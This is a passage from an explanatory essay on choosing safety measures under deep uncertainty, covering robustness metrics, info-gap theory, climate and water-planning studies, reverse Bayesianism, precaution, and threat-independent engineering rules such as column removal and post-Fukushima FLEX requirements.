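Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, used many more models. They built 100 by combining published accounts of economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. For each model, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were true. They then tested every path in every model and calculated the regret each time.

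The path with the smallest worst regret and the path with the smallest average regret both reach zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. They are almost identical until then, but the first begins removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere soon afterwards, while the second waits several decades. Both are unusually fast, since about 80% of the 100 paths reach zero only after 2050.

The two measures agree because emitting too much carbon causes much more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regret from emitting too much is about fifteen times the largest from emitting too little. Most of the highest regrets occur in models where warming slows economic growth permanently, rather than reducing output only in the year of the damage. These models raise both the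 average and the worst regret of slow paths. Economists disagree about whether warming has this lasting effect, so the result depends heavily on which theories of damage Rennels and colleagues included.

They also applied Laplace's rule, which gives all 100 models equal weight and chooses the path with the highest average welfare. That path reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the path with the smallest worst-case regret. They conclude that averaging over models may lead to higher emissions than a robust approach would, and that this finding is not very sensitive to the form of regret.

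However, average regret and average welfare must rank a fixed list of options the same way if the weights and units are the same. Analysts measure regret from the best result in each future, and that result doesn't depend on which option someone chooses. When *u* was either 2 or 10 in the running example, the average loss was 8 under S (the filter) and 9 under G (the generic limit). Their average regrets were 0.5 and 1.5, so S was ahead by 1 on both measures.

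The thirty-year gap must therefore have another cause. Rennels and colleagues optimised the average-welfare path directly, but they chose the path with the smallest average regret from a list of 100 paths, each designed for a single model. This difference could explain the gap, as could their use of different units for welfare and regret. Their results support faster cuts for someone who especially wants to avoid the largest regrets, but they do not show that replacing welfare with regret is enough to justify faster cuts.

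McInerney and colleagues reached a similar result without using regret. They compared the standard economic rule, which maximises expected utility, with two rules from finance that give more weight to the worst cases. Both finance rules led to more near-term spending on emissions cuts. In climate models with a possible catastrophe, the weight given to bad outcomes therefore seems to matter more than whether analysts express those outcomes as regret or as welfare.

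### Water supply in southern England

Water companies must decide decades ahead whether to build reservoirs and pipelines, without knowing how much rain will fall or how many customers they will have. In *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues studied this decision for an area of Sussex over 50 years. They combined 72 possible sequences of river flow with four forecasts of demand to make 288 futures.

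A plan met the requirement in a given future if the risk of a shortage was no higher than it had been in the previous 50 years. Roach and colleagues measured this risk by multiplying the fraction of days with a shortage by the total volume of the shortages. Those 50 years had 20 such days and a total shortage of 388 million litres, so the limit was 0.425.

Roach and colleagues then scored plans in two ways. For robust optimisation, they used the percentage of all 288 futures in which a plan met the requirement, which is also how RDM analysts count successes. A search algorithm improved the plans over 500 rounds. For the info-gap analysis, they generated 28,000 plans at random, arranged the futures in order of severity, and started from the middle one. They moved outwards from one future to the next for as long as the plan kept succeeding, and counted the futures reached. This is more lenient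 than Ben-Haim's definition, because a failure in one direction doesn't stop the search in the others.

At every level of robustness, the cheapest plan cost more under info-gap analysis than under robust optimisation. Info-gap analysis required spending over £60 million to reach a score of just 2%. The scoring explains part of the difference. The info-gap score leaves out any success that the search cannot reach, so a plan can never score higher under info-gap analysis than under robust optimisation, and reaching the same score costs at least as much.

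The two analyses also favoured different construction plans. Among plans scoring above 60%, those from the info-gap analysis regularly started with a large reservoir that would supply 26 million litres a day and cost £47.8 million to build. Those from robust optimisation usually started with a wastewater reuse scheme that would supply 19 million litres a day for £36.7 million, and added smaller sources later.

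Roach and colleagues explain the difference with two possible droughts. One has its worst shortage early, before a cheap plan has added enough water. The other has a larger total shortage, but it comes later. A more expensive plan that adds water early succeeds in both. The cheap plan fails in the first but would succeed in the second. Because the first ranks as less severe, the search stops there and never reaches the second. T, the late shutdown in the running example, had a low info-gap score for the same reason.

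Part of the trouble is that no single order of severity is right for every plan. Roach and colleagues ranked the river flows by how badly the existing water system would cope with them, but a new reservoir or pipeline changes which droughts are hardest to survive. Hall and colleagues avoided this difficulty in the climate study by scaling their uncertain quantities smoothly, partly with ellipsoids. But this method requires a judgement about shape, and that kind of judgement reversed the operator's choice between S and G.

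The starting point mattered less than one might expect from Sniedovich's criticism. Roach and colleagues repeated the info-gap analysis from a milder future and a more severe one, and the best plans changed little, especially those with high scores. A plan that succeeds over most of the 288 futures will succeed around all three starting points. This supports Ben-Haim's claim that highly robust options depend less on the estimate, although the test used only three starting points and a fixed set of futures. Roach and colleagues say the result might not hold in more complex cases.

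All the high-scoring plans from both analyses included a new point for taking water from the River Arun and a pipeline for refilling an existing reservoir in winter. The company had built the first by 2015 and planned the second for 2018. A planner who can't decide between the two measures of robustness could still start with the projects common to both sets of plans.

Roach and colleagues also describe a 2013 water-planning comparison of RDM and info-gap theory by Matrosov, Woods and Harou, in which the two methods selected different best plans. One difficulty was that the info-gap analysis increased all uncertain quantities in proportion, which left out many combinations. For instance, if demand and drought always get worse together, the analysis never tests a plan against high demand in an ordinary year.

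### Where the disagreement comes from

*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) goes beyond comparing pairs of methods and examines the choices that go into any measure of robustness. It divides these choices into four groups: how analysts find the options, sample the futures, turn the results into a score, and identify the most important uncertainties. The paper tests the choices on plans for a city's water supply. Roach and colleagues report that the ranking of the plans varied with the method.

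In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues proposed a framework for predicting when measures will agree. They tested it on water supply in Adelaide, the operation of a lake in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine, and the results were consistent with the framework. A later paper by McPhail says that a common conclusion of recent research is that different measures "sometimes" rank the options differently.

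The table shows how these choices interact in the running example, with scores for S and G on the two ensembles the operator's analysts used. Both ensembles have *v* at 5, 10 and 20. The first has *u* at 0, 2, 8 and 20, and the second has 12 instead of 0.

| Measure of robustness | First ensemble: S | First ensemble: G | Second ensemble: S | Second ensemble: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with a loss of at most 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
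| Average loss | 9.67 | 10.58 | 12.67 | 12.08 |
| Largest regret | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Worst loss | 23 | 21 | 23 | 21 |

In the first ensemble, S is better on the requirement and on average loss, G has the smaller worst loss, and the two tie on largest regret. In the second, G is better on every measure. Replacing one value of *u* changed the average loss and the number of successes but not the worst loss, which occurs when *v* and *u* are both 20.

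Worst loss depends entirely on where the range ends, so it is not necessarily a safer measure. If the analysts had stopped at *u* = 8, the worst loss would have been 11 under S and 15 under G. With *v* going up to 20, G has the smaller worst loss only if the operator allows *u* to exceed 16.

Measures also differ in how cautious they are. Citing Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020) explain in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* that a measure is more risk-averse when it includes more extreme futures. They also distinguish measures that score an option by its own results from those that compare it with the alternatives, as regret does. An operator who must keep her loss below 12 to stay in business has reason to judge options by whether they meet that requirement, whereas one who must explain her choice to shareholders may care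 more about regret.

If one option gives a smaller loss than another in every future, all four measures in the table rank it at least as high, and so does info-gap robustness if both options have the same sets. Measures can disagree only when each option does better in some futures. That is usually the case with a filter and a generic limit, so disagreement is especially likely in the comparison that advocates of generic measures want to settle.

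The usual advice is to calculate several measures. *How robust is a robust policy?*, a 2016 chapter, recommends this, and finds it particularly informative to report a policy's average result separately from the spread of its results. Roach (2016), in *Decision Making Methods for Water Resources Management Under Deep Uncertainty*, recommends additional measures of performance after studying a second water company, in Bristol. This advice helps when the measures agree, but when they conflict, as in the first ensemble, the operator learns that her choice depends on how much she cares about the worst case, and she must decide that herself.

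Adding more futures doesn't necessarily help either. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, found that the effect of the chosen futures depends on complex interactions with the model and the measure. A set of futures that worked well for one measure may therefore not suit another.

### Do the methods lead to better decisions?

Researchers can compare recommendations without learning which one was better. In Sussex, both analyses called for more water earlier than the company had planned, but at most one of the 288 futures will happen. Even that outcome may not show which recommendation was better, since a cheap plan may work by luck and a large reservoir may have been a reasonable precaution even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

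*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) tests decision rules against many possible sets of true probabilities. The rules differ in how far they trust an estimate of those probabilities. An "as-if" rule treats the estimate as correct, while a robust rule protects against all the probabilities within a certain distance of it, set by a confidence level. When the test covered every possible set of true probabilities, neither kind of rule was always better.

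The as-if rule ranked last on worst-case performance. A confidence level of 0.36 gave the best worst case, which suggests that extra caution stops helping past some point, even for someone who cares only about the worst case. But a worst-case test favours caution, so a robust rule's success on it is weak evidence for people with other goals.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel measured what decision-makers give up to gain robustness, using a standard test problem in which a town chooses how much pollution to release into a lake. More pollution brings economic benefits, but too much can change the lake permanently. They compared three versions of RDM that differ in how analysts search for options. In the first, analysts search for policies that do well in a single future. In the second, they repeat the search for several difficult futures. In the third, they search from the start for policies that are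 robust over a whole set of futures.

The more Bartholomew and Kwakkel considered robustness while searching for policies, the better the resulting policies held up when retested across many futures, but the worse they performed in individual reference futures. Letting the town adjust its policy over time increased robustness but did not reduce this loss of performance. Bartholomew and Kwakkel recommend searching in several difficult futures as a practical compromise. Their result also means that analysts who search for options in only one future may leave a robust option out of the comparison.

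All of these tests take place inside a model. To find out whether the methods improve people's decisions, researchers would need to give the same problem to people with and without the analysis and compare their choices by a standard that does not favour either method. They would also need to check whether people understood the analysis, because misreading it could lead someone to choose badly even when its recommendation was good.

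Testing protection against an unlisted hazard would be harder still. Some of the studies come close, because they test options in conditions that were not used to design them. Rennels and colleagues designed each emissions path for one model and tested it in 99 others. But they had all 100 models before they chose the most robust path, so that path was never tested against a hazard missing from the comparison.

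In the Sussex study, Roach and colleagues kept the supply from groundwater and from a neighbouring company constant in every future, because climate change was unlikely to affect either much. They also left out changes in water quality. A plan that met the requirement in all 288 futures would have passed a demanding test against drought and rising demand, but nobody would know how it would cope if pollution closed the wells.

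## Can a decision method take account of hazards nobody has listed?

Every method described so far has the same limitation as the Sussex study. Analysts test the options against possibilities that someone has put in a model, so they can show only that an option is robust to those possibilities.

### What a perfect score leaves out

Robust Decision Making and info-gap theory both give the same score to two options with the same results in every modelled case, even if only one would survive a hazard left out of the model.

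Suppose the operator in the running example tests *v*, the loss from the listed hazard, at 5 and 10, and *u*, all other losses, at 0, 2 and 8. The largest loss in these six futures is 10 under both the filter (S) and the generic limit (G), so both meet her requirement of 12 every time.

She has overlooked two hazards. An intruder with a stolen password could add a loss of 10, which G would halve and S would not reduce. A fault in the software that enforces the limit could lock customers out and add 10 to the loss under G alone. With *v* at 10 and other losses at 2, the stolen password brings the total to 14 under S and 12 under G, so only S fails. The software fault brings the total to 17 under G and leaves it at 4 under S, so only G fails.

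A wider range would have covered the stolen password, which has the same effect as raising *u* from 2 to 12. But no value of *u* represents the software fault, because the formula for G assumes that the limit halves every unlisted loss. To include the fault, she would have to think of it first and then change the formula.

Info-gap theory does not avoid this problem, even though its series of uncertainty sets has no largest member. The sets expand only in the quantities that the analyst has named, and she calculates the loss with the same formula at every horizon of uncertainty. Even within those quantities, Sniedovich proved that an option's robustness is unaffected by anything beyond the horizon at which it first fails.

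Participants in an RDM study can add futures as they think of them, and searching for a plan's weaknesses may help them think of more. But each hazard they add becomes a listed one, so adding hazards does not show that the method can take account of unlisted ones.

### A category for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick dealt with unlisted hazards by adding an "other" category to the list. An analyst cannot work out the probability of that category from how the listed hazards compare with one another. Suppose she thinks that, of the accidents the listed hazards cause, 50% will come from the first hazard, 30% from the second and 20% from the third. If half of all accidents come from something else, the listed hazards cause 25%, 15% and 10% of the total, and the ratios between them are unchanged.

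Past experience provides some evidence about unlisted hazards. If they had a 14% chance of causing an accident each year, twenty years without one would happen only about 5% of the time, so twenty accident-free years are fairly good evidence that the chance is lower. This calculation assumes that the years are independent and alike, which is doubtful for a system that changes every few months.

Past surprises are more informative than an uneventful record. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before as the share of past observations whose kind has appeared only once. If 6 of an operator's 50 past incidents were each the only one of its kind, the chance that her next incident will be of a new kind is roughly 12%. This estimate works only if future incidents arise in much the same way as past ones.

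She can't work out the expected harm from either estimate alone, since a 14% annual chance of an accident means an expected loss of 1.4 units a year if each accident does 10 units of harm, and 1,400 if each does 10,000. She also can't calculate how well a generic measure would work, because its effectiveness is an average over all the hazards in the category, weighted by how much each contributes to the loss, and she doesn't know what the hazards are.

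A measure may work less well against unlisted hazards than against listed ones, because the listed hazards are not a random sample. People list the hazards they have seen or can imagine, and they usually design and test their measures with the same ones in mind.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists have studied how people should revise their beliefs when they discover a possibility they had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not cover this case, because it starts with a complete list of possibilities and removes those that the evidence rules out, but never adds new ones.

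Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build a theory in which the list of possible states of the world can grow. They start with the available actions and their possible results. Each state specifies the result each action would have. With two actions and two results, there are four states. Discovering a third result increases the number to nine, and discovering a third action instead increases it to eight.

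Their main finding is that a discovery should not change the relative probabilities of the old states. If *s* and *t* are two states that the person already thought possible, then:

new probability of *s* ÷ new probability of *t* = old probability of *s* ÷ old probability of *t*

Probability shifts proportionally from the old states to the new ones. This result assumes that discovering the new states doesn't change which of two options a person prefers when the options differ only in the old states.

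In the running example, the actions are S and G, and the possible results are at first success (a loss within the requirement) and failure (a loss above it). Suppose the operator then discovers a third possible result, ruin, and gives the five new states a total probability of 0.10. The starting figures in the table are also invented.

| State of the world | Probability before | Probability after |
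|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| S succeeds, G fails | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| G succeeds, S fails | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Both fail | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Five new states, with ruin under S, G or both | not considered | 0.10 |

Before the discovery, S had a 94% chance of success and G had 92%. If she assigns the whole 0.10 to the state in which S leads to ruin and G succeeds, G has the better chance, at 92.8% against 84.6%. If she assigns it to the opposite state, S has the better chance, at 94.6% against 82.8%. Her choice between S and G depends on the 0.10 and on how she divides it, and the theory determines neither.

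Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the starting probabilities either. This is a fair defence of a theory about consistent beliefs, but the operator's difficulty is that she lacks those probabilities. She also has to choose a safety measure before the hazard is discovered, whereas the theory tells her how to revise her beliefs afterwards.

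Karni and Vierø (2016) later considered people who expect to make discoveries. They show how a person's choices can reveal how likely she thinks she is to discover an unknown result, and how good or bad she expects it to be, even though she cannot imagine it and it may not exist. Someone who pays for generic protection can therefore be consistent. But because the theory infers these expectations from her choices, she cannot use it to check whether she is paying too much.

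The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object to the rule about ratios because a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. Suppose the operator sees heavy traffic at three in the morning and suspects an intruder, since she can't think why an honest customer would be active then. A colleague then mentions that some customers run automatic jobs overnight, which she had never considered. An honest customer should now seem more likely, compared with an intruder, than before. Karni has since generalized the theory with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) so that a discovery can rule out states the person had thought possible, which deals with part of the objection.

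In their 2021 book *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson point out that people seem to learn which situations are likely to involve possibilities they haven't thought of. An operator may reasonably expect more surprises from a new kind of system than from one she has run for years. That gives her a reason to buy extra generic protection for the new system, but she can't infer from this how severe the surprises will be or whether a particular measure would help.

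### Learning from past surprises

In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) ask how a person could conclude that she is overlooking something. In their model, she believes a statement if it is true in every course of events she considers possible. They prove that she can never believe there is something she is unaware of. Whatever she has overlooked is absent from all of those courses of events, so within them she seems to have overlooked nothing.

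Sensible people think they may be overlooking something, and Grant and Quiggin explain this by induction from experience. In their definition, experience supports a statement if the person believes it was true at some time in the past and does not believe it was ever false. Someone who has been surprised knows that she was unaware of something beforehand, so her experience supports the view that she is unaware of something now.

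Other people's oversights are also evidence that we may have overlooked something ourselves. In one of Grant and Quiggin's examples, a buyer and an owner consider the sale of a firm. The buyer doesn't know that the firm may face a lawsuit, and the owner doesn't know about a business opportunity that could make the firm more valuable. The sale looks attractive to both, given what each knows. But the buyer can see that the owner has overlooked something, and should wonder whether he has missed something too. Grant and Quiggin suggest that the buyer might reasonably refuse to trade if the owner could know of something that would cause the buyer a loss.

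The conclusion is hard to dispute, partly because the test is easy to pass. A single surprise is enough, and a period without surprises doesn't count against the conclusion, because nobody can establish that they have overlooked nothing. An operator with one surprise in thirty years therefore gets the same answer as an operator with one every month. To decide how much to spend on protection, either operator would need to know how often surprises happen and how much they cost.

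Ben-Haim also raises the general problem of induction, recalling David Hume's point that every argument from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, so experience cannot prove that assumption. Ben-Haim doesn't recommend ignoring experience, but he thinks it is hard to tell how far to trust a generalisation when knowledge of the surroundings is limited or the system is changing, and new technology often involves both.

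Experience can also support the belief that nothing important is missing. Suppose someone has always noticed unforeseen possibilities at least five steps before they happened. Grant and Quiggin would allow her to treat a problem that will end within five steps as fully understood, though they admit she could still be surprised.

### From surprises to precaution

Grant and Quiggin's companion paper, *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), uses this reasoning to defend precaution. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that counts only known risks will underestimate the harm from poorly understood options. A rule against such options can correct the bias. The strong form of the rule excludes any option open to unfavourable surprises.

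Grant and Quiggin quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who objects that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. They can answer that people understand some options well enough to treat them as safe, so the rule does not reject everything. This answer fails when no option is well understood, for example if a company would face unfamiliar dangers whether it launched a system or left the field to its competitors.

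Even when a safe option exists, the strong form can be too cautious. Suppose a new service looks worth 5 when only the known risks are counted, and not launching it is worth 0. If surprises would lower the service's value by 3 on average, it is really worth 2, and the rule wrongly forbids it. If they would lower its value by 6, it is worth −1, and the rule is right. In general, Grant and Quiggin find that the strong form is justified if and only if maximising expected value, with all the surprises included, would do worse than the safe option.

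Only someone aware of every possibility could calculate whether a precautionary rule does better than maximising expected value. In the decision-maker's own model, the rule can never look better, because the model leaves out unlisted hazards and so includes no benefit from protecting against them. Grant and Quiggin suggest that people can instead judge such a rule by how well it has worked in similar situations, which is reasonable if there are enough of them.

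The same induction can support taking risks. People fund basic research partly because they hope to discover something unexpected, and Grant and Quiggin propose a rule that favours research over a safer development project unless the research's known net cost exceeds a set budget. Evidence that surprises will continue therefore supports precaution only if there is also evidence that the surprises will be mostly bad.

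To avoid excessive caution, Grant and Quiggin propose a modified principle that accepts an option open to bad surprises if it includes a fallback that limits the damage. This comes close to a direct argument for generic measures, since the ability to shut a service down is such a fallback. An operator could then launch a poorly understood service if she had a reliable way to stop it. But the shutdown would have to work even when the surprise happens, and someone who doubts the generic measure will doubt that it would.

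### Modelling losses instead of causes

Another approach is to model the size of the losses without naming their causes, as the operator has done from the start with *u*. Structural engineers do something similar when they ask whether a building would stay up after losing a column, whatever destroyed the column.

This approach works best when many causes lead to a few kinds of harm. A service might lose data because of an intruder, a programming error or a careless employee, and a limit on the data it can reach would reduce the damage in each case. But the harm itself can be new. Karni and Vierø give the example of syphilis, a new result of a familiar activity for Europeans after the discovery of the New World. An operator whose *u* measures only lost money and leaked data might overlook another kind of harm.

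Suppose, though, that *u* does include all the harms that matter. Let *l* be the loss she expects from unlisted hazards over a year without the measure, *r* the share of that loss that the measure would prevent, and *c* the measure's cost. For unlisted hazards alone, her expected total is then:

without the measure: *l*

with the measure: (1 − *r*)*l* + *c*

The measure is worth its cost if the second total is smaller than the first. Subtracting (1 − *r*)*l* from both sides gives the break-even condition:

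*rl* > *c*

Suppose *l* is 4, and G costs 1 and prevents half of the loss. G then saves 2, for an expected gain of 1. If *l* is 2, the operator's original estimate of *u*, G only breaks even on unlisted hazards. It would still be worth buying if the alternative were no protection, because it also halves the loss from the listed hazard.

Her actual alternative is the filter, so *c* must include what she gives up by not buying it. When *v* is 10, S prevents 9 of the listed loss and G prevents 5. Their running costs are the same, so choosing G means losing a benefit of 4. When *r* is 0.5, *l* must therefore exceed 8, which was also the value of *u* at which G became the better choice in the original comparison.

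The table shows how large *l* must be for other values of *r*.

| Share of unlisted loss that G prevents, *r* | *l* needed to cover the running cost of 1 | *l* needed to cover a sacrifice of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 80 |

Because *l* is an expected loss, it is the same for a loss of 8 every year as for a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing 8,000. If losing 8,000 would ruin an operator, the operator may reasonably buy the measure even if *rl* is somewhat below *c*.

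She also has to remember that *r* is a share of the expected loss, not a share of the incidents. Suppose small unlisted incidents happen every other year and cost 1 each, and G would prevent 90% of that loss. Suppose also that a disaster with a 1% annual chance would cost 350, and G would prevent only 10% of that. The small incidents add 0.5 to *l* and the disaster adds 3.5, for a total of 4. G saves 0.45 from the first and 0.35 from the second, so *r* is 0.8 ÷ 4, or 0.2. The saving of 0.8 doesn't cover G's running cost of 1. An operator who knew that *l* was 4 but judged G by the typical incident would think it prevented nearly 90% of the loss and expect a saving of about 3.5.

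Tests can provide some evidence about *r*, for AI systems as for machines, but only for the faults that the testers think of introducing.

### Replacing a single estimate with a range

The operator doesn't need exact values for *l* and *r*. If her colleagues disagree about both but accept that *l* is at least 4 and *r* is at least 0.3, then G saves at least 1.2, which is more than its running cost of 1. More generally, the measure is worth buying over the whole range if the lowest *r* multiplied by the lowest *l* exceeds *c*.

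Her colleagues can then agree on the measure without agreeing on a forecast, as RDM's developers intended. But the conclusion depends entirely on the two lower limits. If the lowest value of *l* falls from 4 to 3, the guaranteed saving is only 0.9. If someone argues that *l* might be close to zero, or that G might not work at all, raising the upper limits won't restore the guarantee. The operator then has to judge how plausible the low values are.

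An info-gap analysis of the same question needs estimates instead of limits. Suppose she estimates *l* at 4 and *r* at 0.5, and both may be too high by the same fraction *α*. G covers its running cost as long as:

4(1 − *α*) × 0.5(1 − *α*) ≥ 1

The largest such *α* is about 0.29, so G is still worth its cost if both estimates are 29% too high. As before, she has to decide whether that margin is enough.

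In this calculation, the unfavourable error is that unlisted losses are *smaller* than she thought, whereas it was that they were *larger* when she asked which measure would keep her total loss below 12. Uncertainty about unlisted hazards helped G there because G tolerates large losses better than S. It does not help G in the same way when the question is whether the measure is worth its cost, so an advocate who appeals to deep uncertainty has to say which question the operator should ask.

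### When the measure causes the harm

During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away from the patients. They did not know how yellow fever spread, and mosquitoes carrying it bred in the bowls. Karni and Vierø use this case to illustrate the discovery of a new link between an action and a result. It also shows that a safety measure can create an unlisted hazard.

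Let *h* be the expected loss from hazards that the measure itself creates. The break-even condition becomes:

*rl* > *c* + *h*

With *l* at 4, *r* at 0.5 and *c* at 1, G is worth its cost only if *h* is less than 1. The operator has no list from which to calculate *h*, and her past surprises suggest that the measure, like the rest of the system, may have unknown faults. A sceptic could assume that *h* is as large as *rl*, so that the measure's benefits and harms cancel out.

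That assumption needs evidence too, and there is reason to expect *h* to be larger for some measures than for others. Ben-Haim's contrast between familiar and new technologies also applies to safety measures, and one of his examples is the uncertain side effects of new immunisation programmes. Operators have had years to find the faults in a widely used access limit, but not in a new automatic shutdown system. The operator can also try a measure on a small scale first, or prefer one that she can easily reverse. Even a simple shutdown can do harm if, for instance, a hospital depends on the service.

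The bowls of water were meant only for ants, so the objection applies to hazard-specific measures such as filters as well as to generic limits. An operator who counts the unlisted hazards that G creates must also count those that S creates, such as the filter blocking an urgent request that it misclassifies as an attack. If *l* is 10, G reduces unlisted losses by 5 but gives up a benefit of 4. She should then choose G only if she expects the hazards it creates to cause less than 1 more in losses than the hazards the filter creates.

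## How do engineers justify protection against unspecified threats?

An operator who wants to justify a generic measure has to show what it would prevent without knowing what will go wrong. Structural engineers and nuclear regulators have faced the same task for decades. They usually list the kinds of damage that could occur, such as the loss of a column, instead of the causes.

### From Ronan Point to a design rule

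Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of flats in East London, built from prefabricated concrete panels. On 16 May 1968, two months after it opened, a gas explosion on the eighteenth floor blew out some of the load-bearing walls. The floors above lost their support and fell, and their weight brought down the floors below, until one corner of the building collapsed. Four people died and 17 were injured.

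The collapse was out of all proportion to the explosion. Engineers call this progressive or disproportionate collapse. Anything else that pushed out a wall panel could have had the same result, so keeping gas out of tower blocks would have dealt with only one hazard. According to the US Department of Defense's design manual *UFC 4-023-03* (2005), England was the first nation to address this kind of collapse explicitly in building standards, and the IRA's bombing campaign gave the British a further reason to do so.

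### Two strategies in the European code

*Eurocode 1* (2006), from the European standards body CEN, covers accidental loads on buildings and bridges and separates two families of strategies. The first starts from an identified cause. If a lorry might hit a pillar beside a motorway, the designer can put up a barrier or make the pillar strong enough to withstand the impact. CEN suggests designing the pillar for a force of 1,000 kilonewtons (kN) in the direction of travel.

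Strategies in the second family limit how far a local failure can spread, whatever started it. One is to check by calculation that the building would remain stable if any one supporting column were removed. CEN recommends limiting the acceptable local damage to 15% of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, on each of two adjacent storeys. If each floor is 500 square metres, 75 square metres may collapse on each of the two storeys.

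If removing a column would cause more damage than this, the designer has to design the column as a "key element" that can resist a pressure of 34 kN per square metre from any direction, roughly the weight of three and a half tonnes on each square metre. The rule names no hazard, but this figure comes from the gas explosion at Ronan Point.

A designer can also tie the building together, so that if a support fails, the floors hang from neighbouring parts of the structure. CEN sets a minimum strength for each tie. In CEN's example of a six-storey department store, the formula gives 66 kN for a six-metre beam, but the designer must provide at least 75 kN.

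The amount of protection depends on how many people a collapse could harm. A family house of up to four storeys needs only ordinary good design, while a small hotel also needs horizontal ties. A ten-storey office block needs either horizontal and vertical ties or the column-removal check. For the largest buildings, and for stadiums with more than 5,000 spectators, CEN asks for a risk assessment that covers "both foreseeable and unforeseeable hazards". Its risk assessment guidance lists "unspecified accidental actions" among the possible hazards. This resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, and assessors face the same problem of deciding what to include in it.

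These figures come from an edition that BSI will withdraw in March 2028. BSI's *Eurocode 1* (2025), the British version of the new edition, supersedes it. The draft of the new edition, DIN's *Eurocode 1* (2023), covered only identifiable accidents and the rules for ties. A summary of the final text, iTeh Standards' *EN 1991-1-7:2025* (2025), refers readers to a companion code for robustness strategies.

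### Removing a column, step by step

The American armed forces use separate manuals for threat-independent protection and protection against specific threats. Marchand, Stevens and colleagues (2006), in *UFC 4-023-03*, trace the "threat independent" guidelines to interim versions of 1999 and 2001, and note that designers use other guidance for a specific threat. The current threat-independent manual, the Department of Defense's *Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse* (2009, revised in 2024), applies to all new military buildings of three or more storeys.

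The Department of Defense argues that there have been too few progressive collapses to estimate the probability of any particular cause. It therefore sets requirements by category, based on how serious the consequences of a collapse would be, judged chiefly by the number of people in the building and the importance of its function. Buildings in the lowest category need no special design, while those in the highest need ties, a column-removal check, and extra strength in the outer columns and walls of the first storey.

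For the check, the designer removes one outer column at a time from three places: near the middle of the long side, near the middle of the short side, and at a corner. She does this on the first storey, at mid-height, on the top storey, and just above any joint between two lengths of column. A regular ten-storey building with one such joint at the third storey therefore has twelve cases.

Here is one of those cases, simplified and with invented dimensions. A steel-framed building has columns every 6 metres along its outer wall. The beam that connects them carries a strip of floor 3 metres wide. The floor weighs 4 kN per square metre, and people and furniture add up to 2.4. The manual's formula combines these as:

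load = 1.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 6 kN per square metre

That puts 18 kN on each metre of beam. With the column in place, the beam spans 6 metres, and the bending moment at its ends is 18 × 6² ÷ 12, or 54 kilonewton-metres (kNm). Without the column, the beam has to span 12 metres, and the moment quadruples to 216 kNm.

The designer then increases the load around the missing column, because a support that disappears suddenly has a greater effect than one that an engineer lowers gently. For bending in a steel frame, the multiplier is 0.9*m* + 1.1, where *m* measures how far a component can bend beyond its elastic limit before it fails. If *m* is 3, the multiplier is 3.8 and the moment becomes about 821 kNm. The beam passes if:

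0.9 × *m* × expected strength ≥ 821 kNm

The 0.9 is a reduction factor from the steel design code. When *m* is 3, the beam needs an expected strength of at least 304 kNm. The designer also checks the beam for shear using a multiplier of 2, which gives a force of 216 kN at each end.

A full analysis normally uses a three-dimensional computer model and covers every beam, column and connection. If any of them fails in any of the twelve cases, the designer has to change the design.

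The analysis doesn't include an estimate of how likely the column is to disappear, but its list of damage states does depend on a rough idea of what might cause them. Inner columns need checking only around underground parking and areas that the public can enter freely, where someone could bring a bomb. A designer also removes two columns together if the distance between them is no more than 30% of the bay's longest dimension, presumably because one event could destroy both.

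### Portable equipment after Fukushima

The earthquake that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant off from the power grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started at all six units, as designed. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. Five of the six units lost all AC power, and operators lost the ability to cool the fuel in Unit 1 after several hours, in Unit 3 after about 36, and in Unit 2 after about 70.

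The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with its *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012), which required plant owners to prepare for an external event worse than any their plant was designed for. The order specified the damage to prepare for, but not the height of a flood or the strength of an earthquake that might cause it. Owners had to assume that every reactor on the site would lose power and normal access to the water that carries away its heat, all at the same time. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they also had to assume that neither would return.

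The industry had proposed FLEX (Diverse and Flexible Mitigation Capability) as a way to cope with such losses. The commission required a response in three phases. Operators first use the equipment installed in the plant, then portable equipment kept on the site, and finally enough equipment and supplies from elsewhere to continue indefinitely. Throughout, they must maintain or restore cooling of the reactor core and the spent fuel, and keep the containment building intact. Existing plants had to comply by the end of 2016 at the latest.

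The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that an accident like Fukushima was unlikely in the United States and that the plants posed no imminent threat. It justified safety measures by citing uncertainty about extreme external events and the principle of defence in depth, which holds that several layers of protection should stand between the fuel and the public. Fukushima had shown that one event could challenge prevention, mitigation and emergency planning together.

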